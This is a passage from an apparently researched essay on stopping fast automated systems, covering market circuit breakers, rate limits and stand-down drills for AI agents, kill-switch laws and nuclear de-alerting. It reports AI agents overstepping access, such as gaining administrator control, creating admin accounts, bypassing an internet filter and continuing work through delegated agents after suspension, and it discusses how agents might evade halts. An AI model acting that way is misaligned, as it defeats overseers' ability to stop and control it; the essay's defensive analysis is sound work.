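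The report also shows how long people take to stop a fast system. CME halted its futures trading by hand. Its staff were on an open conference call with the other exchanges, waiting for the announcement, and each halt still took about a minute. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. An engineer who is busy with something else when an agent fails will probably take longer. Some options exchanges cancelled a total of about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts, but physical damage, such as damage to a power plant's turbine, can't be reversed that way.

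Some economists think halts can make a fall worse. Investors who expect a halt may fear being stuck with their shares while it lasts, so they sell before it begins and push prices closer to the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which the effect appears even though the market has no other flaws. A later version of the work used data on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that price swings and trading volume increased as the market approached the threshold (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). But bad news also pushes markets toward the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was caused by the prospect of a halt.

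The clearest failure was in China's stock market, where a rule introduced in January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day, prices fell 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed the fall reached 7%. Three days later both limits took effect again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

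Other studies differ on whether the magnet effect is common. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts of March 2020. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found that sudden jumps in Chinese index futures became more likely as a halt approached, but volatility and the chance of a price fall did not increase. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found wider price swings immediately after the 2020 halts, along with more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest.

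Halts seem to work best when the trading process itself has gone wrong, as it did in 2010. They help less when prices are falling because of real news, because the news is still bad when trading resumes. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, saw no obvious signs of malfunction in the US market before the 2020 halts and thought it would probably have coped without them. He advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports this, since a halt triggered by volatility produced a weaker magnet effect in its model than one triggered by price.

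An AI agent that suddenly makes two changes a second is more like the first kind of trouble, so the case for halting it is stronger than for halting a falling market. The magnet effect could still appear if an agent's training rewards finished tasks and it can see how much of its allowance is left, since it might rush through changes before the limit stops it. This is speculation, but an operator could test for it by running the agent in a simulator with and without a visible limit.

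Chen also warns against setting a threshold too close to ordinary market movements, as China did. This mistake is easier to avoid at the power plant than on a stock exchange, because the plant's agent normally does 40 tasks a month but could make two changes a second. A cap of ten changes an hour would rarely interfere with its work and would still stop a runaway fault within seconds.

### Where waiting does more harm

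Some defences can't wait for people. A missile that flies just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. If a ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 83 seconds before impact. If 20 missiles arrive together, that leaves about four seconds for each. Neither a rate limit of one interceptor a minute nor a five-minute delay would work against such an attack. Instead, the navy has to restrict what the system may fire at and when the crew may switch it to automatic.

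Electricity grids leave even less time to respond, since a short circuit can destabilise the network in a fraction of a second. Protective relays already handle that emergency, so the danger is no reason to speed up an AI agent that plans maintenance or suggests settings for the next hour.

Network defence falls between these cases. The formula for mistaken actions can also be used to calculate the harm from late ones, by replacing the agent's speed with the attacker's. During the 11-minute average wait for a busy reviewer in the earlier example, an intruder who takes over a new machine every five minutes would gain two more, while one who takes over a machine every second would gain 660.

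Attack speeds vary widely. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm, a program that copies itself between computers, infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, without any AI. The agents at Hugging Face needed almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level control, so an 11-minute wait would have taken up just over 1% of that time. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, reported that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move on from the first machine they entered, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. Those figures are now nearly two years old.

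This range makes claims about "machine speed" hard to use. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for an exercise in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes the scenario as hypothetical. The exercise could help the Army plan for such attacks, but it couldn't show how common they are. Lieutenant General Eubank said afterwards that commanders need to distinguish human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed". Organizational speed may account for much of the delay, as it did at Knight.

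The Army is nevertheless preparing for a fast response. The solicitation for its Project Griffin describes a central component that would decide on and automate defensive actions across the Army's part of the Pentagon network. The first awards are for the part that acts against an intruder. According to MeriTalk, the Army selected two companies from more than 100 proposals. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that the Army could not let "potential fears" keep it from fully embracing the technology.

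The danger Griffin poses will depend on the limits its human operators set, which Pugh did not describe. A central component would let the Army enforce a cap on all automated responses in one place, but a mistake there could also reach the whole network.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends a more gradual approach. In advice issued on 24 July, prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, it said agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders but repeated the May guidance's recommendation to start with low-risk work and expand in stages. It also recommends having a way to interrupt or halt an agent. The agency doesn't say how fast these measures should work, so organisations that follow the advice still have to choose their own limits.

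Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that armed forces overvalue speed in general. It traces the preference to Colonel John Boyd, a US fighter pilot who taught that the side which observes, decides and acts fastest gains the advantage. That made sense for pilots in separate aircraft, but on a network an attacker who corrupts one piece of software may affect every machine that runs it, whereas a disloyal soldier does mostly local damage. The article would therefore keep more people and older equipment in use, although it accepts highly automated systems where speed is critical. It relies on the author's experience of war games rather than on measurements, but Knight's $460 million loss supports the point that an automated error can spread quickly.

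### Fast action within narrow limits

An operator can let an agent immediately take narrow, reversible actions that people have authorised in advance, and slow down everything else. Under the earlier rule for infected laptops, for example, the agent can isolate a few laptops immediately but must wait for a person before isolating a server. This lets it respond quickly to the most common emergencies without permitting it to take the most damaging actions at the same speed.

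In a real attack, the agent could reach its hourly cap of five laptops within seconds. The person who receives the sixth request should therefore be able to raise the cap to 50 in one decision instead of approving each laptop separately. The request is also a useful warning, because an intruder who knows the cap might set off five false alarms before attacking a sixth machine.

Counting actions doesn't work for every threat. Isolating machines one at a time would have been too slow against a worm like Slammer, so network operators blocked the kind of traffic it used to spread. Such a block takes one command per network but affects every machine on that network. It counts as only one action under a rate limit, but it would use up much of a cap on total effect. An operator that wants the block to happen automatically has to decide beforehand which services it can do without, and for how long.

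Protective measures can cause outages. In April 2010 an update from McAfee, a security company, made its antivirus software mistake a normal Windows file for a virus. The software quarantined the file automatically, and computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. People had to repair many of them by hand. Disconnecting thousands of laptops can take days to undo, even if each disconnection is reversible in principle.

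Automatic grid protection has a similar drawback. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several sources of power almost at once after a lightning strike, and automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers to prevent a wider blackout. The equipment worked as designed, and customers had their electricity back within about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also made some trains shut down automatically, and passengers were delayed for hours because some of those trains couldn't restart until a technician arrived.

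An operator can reduce this risk by introducing its automatic measures gradually. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so a fault shows up on a few machines first. An army could do the same with a defensive agent by letting it isolate laptops in one office for a month before extending the permission. The army could also decide in advance what happens if no analyst responds to an isolation. A laptop can stay disconnected until someone checks it, because its owner can borrow another. For a server that carries a headquarters' communications, reconnecting automatically after ten minutes may be safer, even though this could let the intruder back in.

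## Standing a system down and working without it

Software can halt an agent within a second, but work the agent started may continue elsewhere. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military logistics agent after discovering that its data is unreliable. The main screen confirms the suspension, but the agent had already delegated part of the job to another agent, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them.

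Standing a system down therefore has to cover everything the agent set in motion, and people also need another way to do its work. At the power plant, this would take six steps:

1. An engineer orders the agent to stop, and software outside the agent blocks any further commands from it.
2. The plant cancels the agent's credentials and those of every agent it delegated work to.
3. Staff cancel commands that the agent has sent but the equipment has not yet carried out.
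4. The ordinary controls bring the turbine to a safe state, which may be a steady output rather than a full stop.
5. Staff check records that the agent could not have altered, to confirm that it is no longer changing anything.
6. Engineers switch to fallback operation, which means running the turbine by hand or with simpler automation.

### Where each step can fail

An order to stop an AI agent has to reach its harness, the program that connects the agent's model to its tools. In USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that if one company's model becomes unavailable, a harness can switch to another company's and carry on. He says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so the only guaranteed way to stop a rogue agent would be to shut down the internet.

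An agent is easier to stop at a power plant, because the plant controls the computers the agent normally runs on. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told the same newspaper that stopping AI within one building could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting the power. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that emergency controls may need to block an agent's network access and its link to the model, as well as stop its process, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*.

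Cancelling a credential may not take effect at once. Many services check an access token's digital signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. This makes each check fast, but it means the issuer cannot recall a token before it expires. A standard token from Entra, Microsoft's login service, lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's documentation. If the plant's agent received an hour-long token just before the order to stop, and could still make one change a minute, it could make 60 more changes. The plant can prevent this by having the gateway in front of the turbine controls reject the agent's commands, even if its token is still valid.

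When agents share a key, cancelling it stops all of them, so staff may hesitate to cancel it over one agent's odd behaviour. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends a separate key for each agent and says staff should revoke it on the platform of the provider that issued it. Revoking the key still leaves in place any credentials the agent has found or created for itself, such as the 22 administrator accounts OpenAI's responders had to remove in July.

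Staff who shut down an agent can easily forget the commands it has already sent. In the earlier example of a five-minute delay, a faulty agent had 600 changes waiting to take effect. If the plant cut off the agent but left the queue alone, the turbine would still receive all 600. Deleting the whole queue can also be dangerous. If an agent had opened a bypass valve and queued a command to close it ten minutes later, deleting that command would leave the valve open. Staff therefore need to know what each waiting command is for, which is much easier if the agent had to submit related commands as a group.

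People cannot reliably confirm that a system has been stood down from a dashboard or the agent's own account. Eurasia Review recommends comparing records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects, and reducing the agent's permissions if those records are missing. Even a careful search can miss something, as when OpenAI found one more version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack after staff had reported shutting them all down.

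### When stopping is dangerous

Some equipment becomes unsafe if its controller stops. Suppose an agent at a water utility is filling a tank, and water flows in 2 cubic metres a minute faster than it flows out. If the agent halts and the pump keeps its last setting, a tank with 60 cubic metres of free space will overflow in half an hour. Stopping the pump as well prevents the overflow, but customers may eventually run out of water.

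Nuclear reactors are an extreme case of a system that is still dangerous after it shuts down. Immediately after the chain reaction stops, the fuel still produces about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full heat output, so cooling has to continue. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

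CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise infrastructure owners to decide in advance when to return a process to conventional automation, such as when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety threshold. They also want owners to update their existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. At the power plant, the engineers might plan to take control away from the agent in stages.

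| Stage | What runs the turbine | Reason for moving to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The agent adjusts settings within fixed limits | The agent has passed its tests |
| Advice only | Engineers enter the settings, with the agent's recommendations | The agent's predictions fall below the accuracy threshold |
| Agent off | A conventional controller holds a steady output | The agent exceeds its permissions, or its records are missing |
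| Shutdown | The safety system stops the turbine | A reading leaves its safe range |

A process that needs constant adjustment must have its conventional controller ready before the agent loses access, so part of step 6 has to happen before step 2. The plant can keep the controller running all the time and have the agent adjust only its targets. If the agent becomes unavailable, the controller keeps using the last safe target.

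Standing a system down in stages can also confuse people. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall. The disconnection was reasonable without reliable airspeed readings, but it left a surprised crew with an aircraft that behaved differently from the one they were used to. Operators taking over from an AI agent likewise need to know which protections they have lost, with enough time to act on that knowledge.

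Stopping a network-defence agent creates a different risk, because an intruder might be able to disable the defence by faking a malfunction that triggers the halt. The halt should therefore leave the agent's existing blocks in place until a person reviews them, except on systems that people can't do without.

### What a stand-down drill should test

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations give AI agents access to their systems only after the agents pass a "stand-down drill". The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article recommended that the drill cover agents working as a team, since testing agents one at a time can miss what several can do together.

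In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill that a broadband company could run to test whether it can stop an AI agent. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a supplier message and an account update that are both held in a queue. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work, and whether the logs recorded everything. In a separate test, the agent must summarise a document without obeying an instruction planted in it, such as a fake new security policy.

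The drill should also include an agent that staff have instructed to ignore the stop order and finish the job by any route available in the test system. If an agent stops because it was asked to, the organisation learns only that this agent cooperated on that occasion. It has much better evidence that its controls work if the gateway and the credential service stop an agent that is trying to continue.

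For the power plant, passing could require all of the following:

- The last command reaches the turbine before a deadline based on how quickly a fault could cause damage.
- Every credential fails when staff try to use it, including those of delegated agents.
- Staff have cancelled each waiting command or deliberately let it finish.
- The gateway's records agree with the turbine's own instruments.
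- Operators keep the turbine running safely for a full shift without the agent.

The deadline should apply to every run rather than to the average. Eurasia Review argues that an average can hide an occasional delay long enough to cause an accident. If nine stops take 5 seconds each and one takes 10 minutes, the average is about 65 seconds.

One successful drill isn't strong evidence either. If a stand-down procedure works in all n independent drills, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. After 30 clean drills, the true rate could still be about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean drills. Software can run hundreds of drills overnight on a copy of the plant's systems, but the parts that need operators are slower and more expensive to repeat. The calculation also assumes that real emergencies resemble the drills.

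The plant should repeat the drill whenever it changes the model or gives the agent a new tool, more permissions or a new way to delegate. Restarting the agent after a real stand-down doesn't fix whatever made it fail, so the plant could return it to the advice-only stage first and restore its write access once engineers have found the cause.

### How OpenAI stopped and paused its own models

According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI now sends automated alerts about suspicious activity by its agents to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is better than Knight Capital's approach of looking for the cause while its system kept trading.

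An agent that acts twice a second could still complete 3,600 actions in the half hour before the deadline. The Hugging Face attack was slow enough that the rule could have stopped it, but only if the responders had recognised that an alert was serious. In June OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert, and they might have done the same under the new rule.

OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" (Reuters, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, 2026). The company wants software to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

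OpenAI has also paused whole areas of its work. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra, then its next model, wherever that work did not meet its new security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI says it began monitoring everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

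A broader pause followed in September. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. It then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an end to this pause.

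These are real reductions in readiness, and they delayed work that OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to finish. But OpenAI decides when it is confident enough to resume, and that condition is too vague for outsiders to check. A mandatory evaluation is more definite, provided that failing it blocks the next step. A training run is also much easier to pause than a service that other people depend on, such as the electricity supply.

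### Should the law require a shutdown switch?

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a company to do so. Fines would reach up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September, when members of Congress introduced related bills. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that an attempt to fast-track one of them, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed in the Senate.

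Lieu acknowledges that the government has already found a way to take models offline. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most powerful models, after the government concluded that their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Lieu considers this an argument for his bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

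California is considering a similar power. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Independent experts would periodically test the shutdown procedures, and an order would stay in force while a company challenged it in court, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Lawmakers can introduce legislation based on these proposals starting 7 December.

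The two largest developers had already told Newsom what they would accept. In a letter of 20 October, OpenAI supported a legal duty to build "effective shutdown controls" and use them when a threat arises. It said no universal shutdown button exists, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Depending on the problem, a company might need to stop a training run, isolate one agent, withdraw its tools or suspend a service. OpenAI wants developers, computing providers and the companies that use the models to each be responsible for what they control. Anthropic proposed "circuit breakers" that could cut off one agent, one customer or a whole model. It also proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a system once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm.

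Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant in a paper published on 4 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. A law would be redundant if it only required companies to be able to switch off services they host themselves, since they can already do that, but a duty to prove that a shutdown reaches every running copy, credential and delegated task would not be. The version that OpenAI overlooked in July shows how hard that can be to prove.

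Other critics think a mandate could do harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that it could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing no more than the law requires. A commentary in CyberScoop compares the Kill Switch Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan to put encryption chips in telephones while keeping a way to decrypt the calls. The commentary warns that mandatory controls would create new weaknesses for attackers to use. This is a serious objection to any remote switch, because the power to shut down thousands of customers' systems is itself a form of standing access. Whoever stole it could disable a military's AI tools at the start of an attack. The switch therefore needs the same protections as other dangerous permissions, including approval by more than one person.

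OpenAI points out that a developer may be unable to stop copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Britain's government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cyber security bill partly because blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. The most useful duty for a power plant or a military command is probably the narrower one of showing that it can stop its own agents without its supplier's help. If it can't, it will have to wait for a company that may have thousands of other customers to deal with.

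### When the supplier stops the model

A supplier may also withdraw a model that its customer still needs. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said he had found dozens of restrictions in AI contracts covering commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. He said a model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator violated the terms, iTnews reported. Michael did not name the supplier or describe a case where this had happened.

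The US government caused the June withdrawal, the clearest so far. A customer that worries only about its supplier's policies will overlook government orders, court rulings, bankruptcies and ordinary outages, any of which can have the same effect.

Replacing a model can take months. President Trump banned Anthropic from government business after its dispute with the Pentagon over contractual limits on the use of Claude, but he gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Military and industry sources told CBS News that Maven's operator interface still relied on Claude at the exercise in Morocco in May. That use fell within the phase-out period, but it suggests that the Pentagon was not ready to do without the model at short notice, even though it considered Anthropic a security risk.

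An operator can reduce this dependence by testing a second supplier's model in advance. It could then switch models to keep a useful agent working, although the same ability makes a rogue agent harder to stop. A person should have to approve the switch, because a bad instruction or harness fault that made the original agent fail could also affect the new model. Different models also behave differently with the same tools, so the replacement has to pass its own drill. The operator also needs a fallback that doesn't use AI, since both suppliers may depend on the same data centres and a government order could cover both.

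### The skills people lose

People may be unable to take over from an AI that has done their work for years. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff can lose the manual skills they would need during an AI failure, but their guidance doesn't measure the loss. Research on pilots and doctors suggests how this happens.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though many rarely practised flying by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If the same is true of plant operators, they may remember how to close a valve but fail to notice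 when one needs closing.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. If the AI did cause the fall, even experienced doctors became worse at unaided examinations within months of its introduction.

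Both studies suggest that operators should practise diagnosing problems as well as using the manual controls. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend teaching staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear. A plant could do this every week by having an engineer assess the turbine before seeing the agent's recommendation. This takes a few minutes, and the agent can stay on.

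### What it costs to stay ready

Manual operation can limit the damage when computers fail. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Utility crews closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Kim Zetter, *Wired*, 2016) notes that many American grid systems lack this manual backup, so restoring power there could be much harder.

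Improvising a fallback can be expensive. In March 2019, ransomware, which locks files and demands payment to unlock them, disabled computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. The company switched many operations to manual work, and some of its factories ran well below normal output. It estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner, or more than $60 million, in the first half of that year.

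Regular practice costs far less. Suppose the power plant has five crews, and each runs the turbine without the agent for one eight-hour shift every three months. That makes 20 shifts, or 160 hours, a year. If the plant runs continuously, it gives up about 1.8% of what the agent normally saves. It may also need a simulator for emergencies that are too dangerous to practise on a real turbine, and extra supervision while the crews are learning.

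The larger cost is keeping enough staff to run the plant by hand. If a shift needs two operators with the agent and four without it, the plant has to pay for two people it seldom needs or be able to call them in quickly. It could also reduce output while the agent is off, so that two operators can cope. Managers will be tempted to cut the spare staff after a few years without an emergency. If they do, switching off the agent would also mean switching off the turbine, and an engineer who suspects a fault will be much slower to do it.

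## Taking nuclear weapons off high alert

De-alerting nuclear missiles means making them slower to launch. In terms of the always/never dilemma, it makes a prompt launch less certain in order to make a mistaken one less likely. A state that does this must consider what a rival could do before its missiles were ready again, whereas a power company that slows its agent down has only its own plant to consider. Governments and analysts have argued about de-alerting since the 1990s.

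### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) explains why both the United States and Russia planned for it. Each feared a surprise attack on its missile silos and its leaders, and each wanted to be able to strike thousands of targets in reply. Because silos can't move, the missiles in them have to be launched before the attack arrives.

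A land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near Norway could reach Moscow within 15. Russian procedures therefore allowed less than 15 minutes for the whole response, with a few minutes each to detect the attack, decide what to do and send the order. US military personnel have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

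On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw an unidentified rocket rising off the coast of Norway. As its stages separated, it looked like several missiles. President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers by telephone while holding the electronic case he would have used to order a launch. After about eight minutes, officers worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea. The rocket was an American probe for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the right people.

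Blair and colleagues used this incident to imagine what would have followed if Yeltsin had ordered an attack. Everything after the first row of the table is hypothetical.

| Minutes after the rocket's launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Russian radar detects the rocket and officials assess the danger |
| 7–13 | The Russian president orders a launch and the order goes to missile commanders |
| 14–20 | Russian missiles take off, US satellites detect them and US officials get a first assessment |
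| 21–27 | US radars pick up the missiles, which leads to a second assessment |
| 28–34 | The US president receives final recommendations |
| 35–41 | The US president orders a launch and American missiles take off |
| 42–48 | The first Russian warhead destroys Washington |

In this scenario, Russia attacks because of a false alarm, and the United States correctly detects the attack. Each country's safety therefore depends partly on the quality of the other's sensors, and in 1997 only a third of Russia's modern early-warning radars were working.

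The two countries could then have fired more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. By 2017 each kept about 900 weapons ready to launch within minutes, according to *We’ve Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too* (Wright, 2017). Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises, but that launch on warning can still leave them "mere minutes".

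### The training tape and the sunlit clouds

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. The false warning came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning computers. Missile crews went to a higher state of readiness, and about ten fighter aircraft took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president. Officers then spent about six minutes checking the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. NORAD later built a separate centre for running tests.

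The officers had a second source of evidence and enough time to consult it. They could take six minutes to check because the missiles would have needed 25 minutes to arrive, but six minutes would have been at least 40% of the time that Russian procedures allowed in the 1990s. The precautions could also be reversed, since fighters can turn around, but neither country can order its missiles to self-destruct after launch.

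The second false alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because they could detect missiles only above the horizon. Petrov knew the system was new and "untested" (Getto 2026, *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*). He also thought a real attack would start with far more than five missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

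Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the report too, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did. His case still shows the limits of relying on a person's doubt to catch a false alarm. He doubted the warning partly because it showed so few missiles, and he would not have had that reason if the fault had produced a massive attack like the one on NORAD's screens. Waiting for the radars would have exposed either error, however convincing it looked.

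A small yearly risk of misjudging an alarm adds up. Science for Peace, a Canadian organisation, calculates that a risk of 1% a year is more dangerous over 30 years than one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The 30-year risk is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, compared with 17% for one pull. Nobody knows the real yearly risk. By the 3/n rule used earlier for stand-down drills, 50 years without a mistaken launch is consistent with any yearly risk from close to zero to about 6%.

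### Ways to slow a launch

Blair and colleagues proposed separate measures for silos, submarines and truck-mounted missiles. They wanted the United States to act first, without waiting for a treaty, and expected Russia to follow. The measures differ in how long they take to reverse and whether the other state could verify them. The table also includes detargeting, which the two governments had already adopted.

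| Measure | What reversing it takes | Whether a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detargeting (removing target coordinates from missiles) | Seconds | No |
| Pinning open the switches that let a silo missile's engines ignite | A maintenance crew's visit to each silo | By inspecting the silo |
| Immobilising silo lids | Heavy equipment, such as a crane, at each silo | By inspection, and perhaps by satellite |
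| Moving warheads into storage | Weeks | By satellite and inspection |
| Disabling truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | By inspection |
| Holding submarines at sea on low alert | At least 24 hours | Not without elaborate arrangements |
| Keeping submarines out of range | The time to sail back, possibly days | Hardly, though satellites can count submarines in port |

For missiles in silos, the strongest measure is to remove the warheads and store them elsewhere, because this is slow to reverse and easy to see. But Russian experts said their country had nowhere to store so many. They considered cheaper alternatives, such as removing the battery that powers a missile's guidance in flight, or replacing its nose cone with a flat cover that would protect the warheads but prevent the missile from flying. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, another article from 1997, suggested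 storing the guidance units of American MX missiles inside their own silos, placing heavy objects on silo lids, and removing the explosive charges that blow the lids open. Parts kept in the silo cost little to store, but crews can reinstall them quickly without satellites detecting it.

A single reversal time can also be misleading, because some missiles will be ready long before the rest. Suppose 50 crews have to remove the pins from 500 missiles, and each missile takes two hours including travel. The whole force would be ready after 20 hours, but a rival would worry about the first 50 missiles, which would be ready after two.

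About half of the American missile submarines at sea in 1997 were already on a lower alert that took some 18 hours to reverse, so a 24-hour delay would not have been a radical change. American crews could lengthen the delay by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board, but Russian crews couldn't reach their missiles from inside the vessel. Keeping submarines out of range also adds delay, since one that is 2,000 kilometres out of range needs 54 hours to return at 37 kilometres an hour.

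A rival can't easily check any of this, since submarines survive by staying hidden. A navy that revealed its submarines' positions to prove they were out of range would also show the rival where to attack them. The silo measures are much easier to verify because the rival already knows where the silos are.

Blair and colleagues planned to use inspections allowed under the START I arms treaty, which expired in 2009. Inspections under its successor, New START, stopped in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Satellites can still monitor silos and ports, but checking that a switch is pinned would require a new agreement.

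### What governments have done

The largest reduction took days and involved no treaty negotiations. At the end of September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers to stand down. For decades, many of them had been ready to take off within minutes. Air force crews soon unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles in silos and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. A week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. He also promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness and confined the country's rail-based missiles to their bases.

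This shows that two rivals can lower readiness quickly without first agreeing on how to verify it. But the circumstances helped. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and neither government expected an attack from the other. START I also already required the United States to eliminate the missiles that Bush took off alert, so he gave up little that he had planned to keep.

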